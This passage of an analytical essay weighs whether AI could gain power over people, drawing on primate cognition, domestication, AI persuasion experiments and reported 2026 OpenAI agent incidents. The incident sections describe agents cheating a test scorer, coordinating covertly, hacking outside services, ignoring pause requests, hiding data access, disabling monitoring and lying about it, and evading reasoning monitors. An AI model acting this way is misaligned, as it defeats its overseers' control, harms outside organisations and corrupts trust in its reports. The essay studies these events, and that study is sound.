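Even small children should do better than apes at most things if people are powerful because each of them is generally cleverer than an ape, but they should be ahead mainly on social tasks if people's main advantage is a talent for learning from one another. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were too young to have learned to read or count at school.

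Each of them did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks they had to find hidden rewards, compare quantities and use simple tools. In the social tasks they had to follow someone's gaze, understand a pointing finger, or watch a person solve a problem and then solve it themselves. These are the average shares of correct responses:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
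|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Among the chimpanzees, 74% reached a reward with a stick, compared with 23% of the children. The children's largest lead was in learning from a demonstration, which Herrmann and colleagues tested with only three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks would be about 20 percentage points instead of 38.

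de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the tests put apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions from a member of their own species. The apes were alone, confined, and had to take their cues from a human. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would have hurt the apes on physical tasks too, so only the tester's species could explain the pattern. The one earlier study that compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference, and the children had in fact been shyer than the apes. Still, one of the team, Tomasello (2018), later wrote that further research had required him to soften a related claim, that children imitate what a demonstrator does while chimpanzees only try to get the same result.

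The equal scores on physical tasks are hard to interpret. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons had results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either monkeys and ravens are about as clever as apes, or the tests are too coarse to detect the difference. If they are too coarse, they could also have missed a general advantage in the children. Such an advantage might also appear only later in childhood, whereas the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

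Individual intelligence and social learning may not be separate explanations. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. This fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone.

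### Why the objection cuts both ways

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's power comes from what earlier people discovered and from how many people now work together. By this reasoning, a machine that was only as intelligent as a person should achieve about as much as Alice, unless it could draw on the same culture as Bob.

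But AI systems can draw on this stock of knowledge, because they have read much of what people have written. Grace's best guess is that they will be better than people both at extracting knowledge from it and at coordinating. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that they can also pool what they learn, so they needn't rely on teaching and language as people do. Pooling removes the losses in Henrich's model, because an exact copy has an α of zero, and even ten copies could preserve a skill forever. β would also be zero, so the copies would improve only by learning something new. If people got ahead of gorillas by sharing knowledge, AI systems' ability to share it may be a better reason to worry about them than individual brilliance was.

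AI systems, however, start inside a culture that people built and can still use. People can read an AI system's proof or take a drug it designed, whereas a gorilla gets nothing from a human library. Grace expects AI systems mostly to add to the shared stock of knowledge, since a separate stock would have to compete with the work of a whole society. A system twice as clever as any person wouldn't have technology twice as good, though it could at most buy more of the same technology.

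She makes an exception for work that depends on the single best mind. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems only up to difficulty 9. A machine that solves a problem of difficulty 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass humanity as a whole at that work.

People benefit from this shared stock of knowledge only while they can access and understand what AI systems add to it. When copies of an AI system combine changes to their weights, they pool what they have learned in a form that nobody can read. An AI company can also keep its systems' discoveries secret. In those cases, people outside the company would be closer to the gorilla's position, although the company might not be.

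### When the less intelligent party steers

Animals and even microbes can steer more capable animals, though Hinton gives the baby as his one good example of a less intelligent party in control. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers. The chick pushes the warblers' own eggs out of the nest, and its rapid calls sound like a whole brood. The warblers keep feeding it until it is several times their size. The rabies virus has no mind, but it often makes an infected dog aggressive and spreads through saliva when the dog bites.

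Babies have an advantage that cuckoos and viruses lack, because parents' genes survive through their children. Biologists express this in Hamilton's rule, by which a tendency to help a relative can spread if

r × B > C.

B is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, C is the number the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related. For a parent and child, r is 1/2. For a warbler and the cuckoo chick it raises, r is zero, so the warbler's care is a mistake, and natural selection favours warblers that avoid it. Some warblers throw out eggs that look wrong, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like their hosts'.

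In all these cases, the weaker party relies on responses that evolved over a very long time. People have no such history with AI systems, and no genetic relatedness to them that would favor AI systems caring for people. The cuckoo's method is also risky against an opponent that can work out what is happening. People worked out how rabies spreads, and vaccinating their dogs has brought the virus mostly under control wherever they do it. Parents, by contrast, usually know that their baby is influencing their behavior and don't want that to stop.

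Machines also have weaknesses that less able players can exploit. Russell told the Senate that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using a strange but legal style of play. Developers then trained programs against this trick, but researchers found others. A weakness like this might let people stop a superhuman system once, but it would be a poor basis for lasting control over a system that could study its own defeats.

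### Domestication

Domestication is a happier precedent in one respect, since both species multiplied, but it left humans in control. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. People decide which cattle breed and when they die. Mohseni describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care, and gives mitochondria as a much older example. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Their partnership with the host cell has lasted, but most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, which put the host in control of them.

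They also depend on the stronger side continuing to need the weaker one. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915. The animals could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors and cars replaced them, and by 1960 the country had about three million.

In this comparison, people are currently the breeders. Developers decide which AI systems to copy, change or retire, and Carlsmith considers this a more important objection to the gorilla comparison than the one about mice. Chimpanzees did nothing on purpose to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* makes the general point that natural selection doesn't look ahead. A developer, however, can test a system before releasing it and start again if something is wrong. People could lose this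 position without any conflict if AI systems came to do most of the work of designing and testing their successors.

Selection can change an animal's motives quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing the ones that tolerated people best. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact. The farms had already kept foxes for decades, so he didn't start with wild animals, but the result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to breed a trait such as care for people.

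Breeders don't always get what they want. In the 1990s the poultry scientist William Muir worked with a commercial strain of hens that breeders had selected for how many eggs each bird laid. When the hens shared cages, many pecked one another to death. Carlsmith likewise warns that controlling the process may not be enough to produce the intended results. Breeders could at least see that the hens were fighting. An AI system that knows developers are testing it might pretend to have the traits they want, which a fox bred for tameness can't do.

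## What present AI systems have gained from their advantages

AI systems already do better than most people at persuasion and hacking, two of the skills on Bostrom's list. We can therefore look at who has gained from these skills so far, and what they have gained.

### Persuading better than experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. These are the average effects on opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

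| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | Another eight hours with the AI | 9.7 |
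| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to give information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose their own topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only one point, which could easily be chance. Professional Go players got better by studying programs, but the debaters couldn't copy the AI's main technique of writing a great deal very quickly.

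The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims a group made strongly predicted how persuasive it was. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made them.

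The AI won by speed rather than by the deep understanding of people that Bostrom's "social manipulation" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for speed turns out to include ordinary text conversation. Their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests is still untested, because people can agree with a policy without acting against their interests.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The experiment measured behaviour and not just survey answers, but participants could lose at most £1.

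Most of the effect on opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on them had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

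### From persuasion to authority

Suppose a campaign had such conversations with a tenth of all voters, and a point of opinion were worth a point of the vote. Just afterwards, the vote would have moved by

0.1 × 12.9 ≈ 1.3 points,

which could decide a close election. Ten months later, it would have moved by only about 0.2 points. The campaign would also have to find millions of voters who were willing to chat about policy for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to do it.

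If the campaign won, its candidate would take office and the AI would gain nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the influence to go to people. It could go to governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the best systems, or to the AI companies, which can decide what positions their models argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with richer rivals. These outcomes all fit Patel's and Grace's view that the owners and users of AI benefit from its abilities.

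Hinton's claim that an AI system would talk people out of switching it off is about a much smaller audience. Among participants who at first opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. If an AI system had a 48% chance of persuading each of three officials, and all three had to agree to leave it running, it would succeed about 11% of the time (0.48³).

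That figure could be much too high, since the officials would know they were talking to an AI and that their job was to resist it. It could also be much too low, since the participants talked to a stranger, usually for a few minutes, whereas a minister might consult the same AI adviser every day for years. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A far more capable system might also find methods that work better than presenting many facts, and an experiment on 2026 models can't rule that out.

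### Reaching systems without keeping them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, without giving the agents direct internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, learned about the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

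According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

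The attack was worse because the agents pooled what they learned. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and continued where others had stopped, and OpenAI thinks they could do far more together than any of them could alone. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

Agents had begun leaving one another unauthorised messages before the message board, on 12 May, during training. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and staff began stopping the tests that day. The company then deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

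The agents therefore had wide access but no lasting control, because people could still shut them down once they found out. But people were slow to find out, which illustrates the argument from speed on a small scale. The agents spent much of their time on the test they were taking. If they had spent those 68 days making themselves hard to stop, an alarm on the last day might have come too late.

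Other cases took even longer to find. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, relaying a report in Fortune, describes four from June 2026, three of which OpenAI discovered only in August or September. In one, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it to buy something it needed for its task. In another, a model assigned to look up public information changed an organisation's internal system and kept its access after someone undid the changes. It downloaded 147,451 rows of private data and didn't report this to its evaluators.

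The last case comes closest to lasting control, because undoing the damage didn't remove the model's access. Even so, that access was limited to one system and gave the model no control over the people who ran it.

By then OpenAI had listed 19 incidents. It had also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The company called the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had identified, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), but it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. The count can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would miss an agent that had hidden successfully, which is the case that would matter most.

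### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood Research read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some joined to get answers to particular tasks, and others to get access that the whole group could use. The agents tried many ways of hiding their cheating from the scorer, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

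OpenAI's account is similar. No model OpenAI had tried had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and the agents' days of attacking another company didn't raise their scores at all.

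Nothing in this incident suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone, so it is consistent with LeCun's point about domination. But it counts against the more comforting idea that a limited task gives a system little reason to seek power, because the agents' task was only to pass a test. They stood to gain very little from the attack, and in the end gained nothing, so they must have thought the downside of trying was even smaller, or not considered it at all. Some continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised.

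Training may explain why the models cheated despite the drawbacks. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. Yoshua Bengio suggests, according to Financiarul, that the scorers rewarded cheating whenever they failed to see it. If he is right, better scoring could remove much of the problem, but it would have to improve as the models do. In one of the June cases, the scorer was an AI model that didn't consistently flag the misconduct.

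The evidence on motive has limits. OpenAI restricted the outside investigation to the agents' behaviour and reasoning, mostly in the week from 7 to 13 July, and supplied about 1,300 transcripts. A model's writing may also not reflect everything that drives its behaviour. A system that wanted power for its own sake, and knew that people read its reasoning, would have good reason not to write that goal down.

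### Pauses, and what came after them

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing part of its training for two weeks, while smaller training runs and tests continued. In September, another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

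Late in September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

These decisions are good evidence that people at OpenAI still had authority over its models, and no agent had a say in the pause. OpenAI says that its new security standards have been expensive and have delayed its research. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, it also said that people still set its research priorities. That is the company's own description, but nothing in the incidents contradicts it.

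But the pauses covered only training and internal work, which are the easiest things to stop, and not the models that customers were already using. Judging by Gangwar's dates, OpenAI even launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during its September pause. An 11-day break in a laboratory doesn't test whether people could switch off a system that firms and governments depend on.

The pauses were also short, and OpenAI has strong reasons to keep them short. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after cancelling GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to go public, and while OpenAI was raising money. The timing fits the view that competition pushes companies to release models early, but it would also fit if the engineers had simply fixed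 the faults.

The model's test results don't settle which it was. They appear in OpenAI's safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and the blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In most tests of whether it follows its developers' intentions, the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These results compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much of GPT-6.1's misconduct remained.

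One restriction outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Competition hadn't reversed this restriction by November.

Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to find ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, but they may not be reliable enough for that yet. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in two cases in October, agents weakened the company's internal monitoring, and one then falsely denied it.

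### Doctors and students who had used AI

While OpenAI was learning to restrain its agents, other people were coming to rely on much less capable systems. The best-known measurement of this reliance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four clinics in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were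 missing adenomas in six more patients out of every 100.

The study is a reason to worry and to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't show that AI caused the whole drop. The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign clinics to use the software at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The results with AI also suggest that something else changed, because those examinations found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although software of this kind usually raises the rate in randomised trials.

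Experiments on learning are stronger evidence because researchers can decide who gets the AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that gave teacher-prepared hints, or no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and the hinting one by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without one, while students who had used the hinting chatbot did about as well as those who had practised without one.

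A smaller experiment in 2026 had a similar result with adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, half of them with an AI assistant. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster. On a quiz right afterwards, the programmers who had used it averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

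AI can also improve learning. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a good interactive class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The harm in the other two experiments therefore came from using AI to get the work done, which is how most employers would want their staff to use it. A tax office will probably be pleased with trainees who clear twice as many files with the system's help, and it won't see what they have failed to learn until the system is off.

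### Following wrong advice

People who rely on AI also have to notice when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of scans that the radiologists classified correctly:

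| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the radiologists did not have the patients' earlier scans.

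Training in using AI may not be enough to prevent this. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those who received advice with errors planted in half of it scored about 73%.

It can still make sense to rely on a system that sometimes misleads you. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would classify 65% of scans correctly by herself. If the system is right with probability q, then by Dratsch's figures she gets

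79.7% × q + 19.8% × (1 − q)

right with its help. That is more than 65% as long as q is above about 75%. A hospital with a system that is right 95% of the time would do well to use it, and would gradually end up with radiologists who seldom had to disagree with it.

These findings support the early steps of the case from dependence. People hand over work for good reasons, may learn less or grow less careful as a result, and often don't catch the system's mistakes. This can happen even when the system is less intelligent than its users, since software that marks spots in a bowel has far less general intelligence than a doctor. The findings don't support the later steps. The Polish doctors could still do colonoscopies without AI, though apparently less well, and nobody measured how quickly they would recover with practice. Any power their reliance created belonged to the company that sold the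 software.
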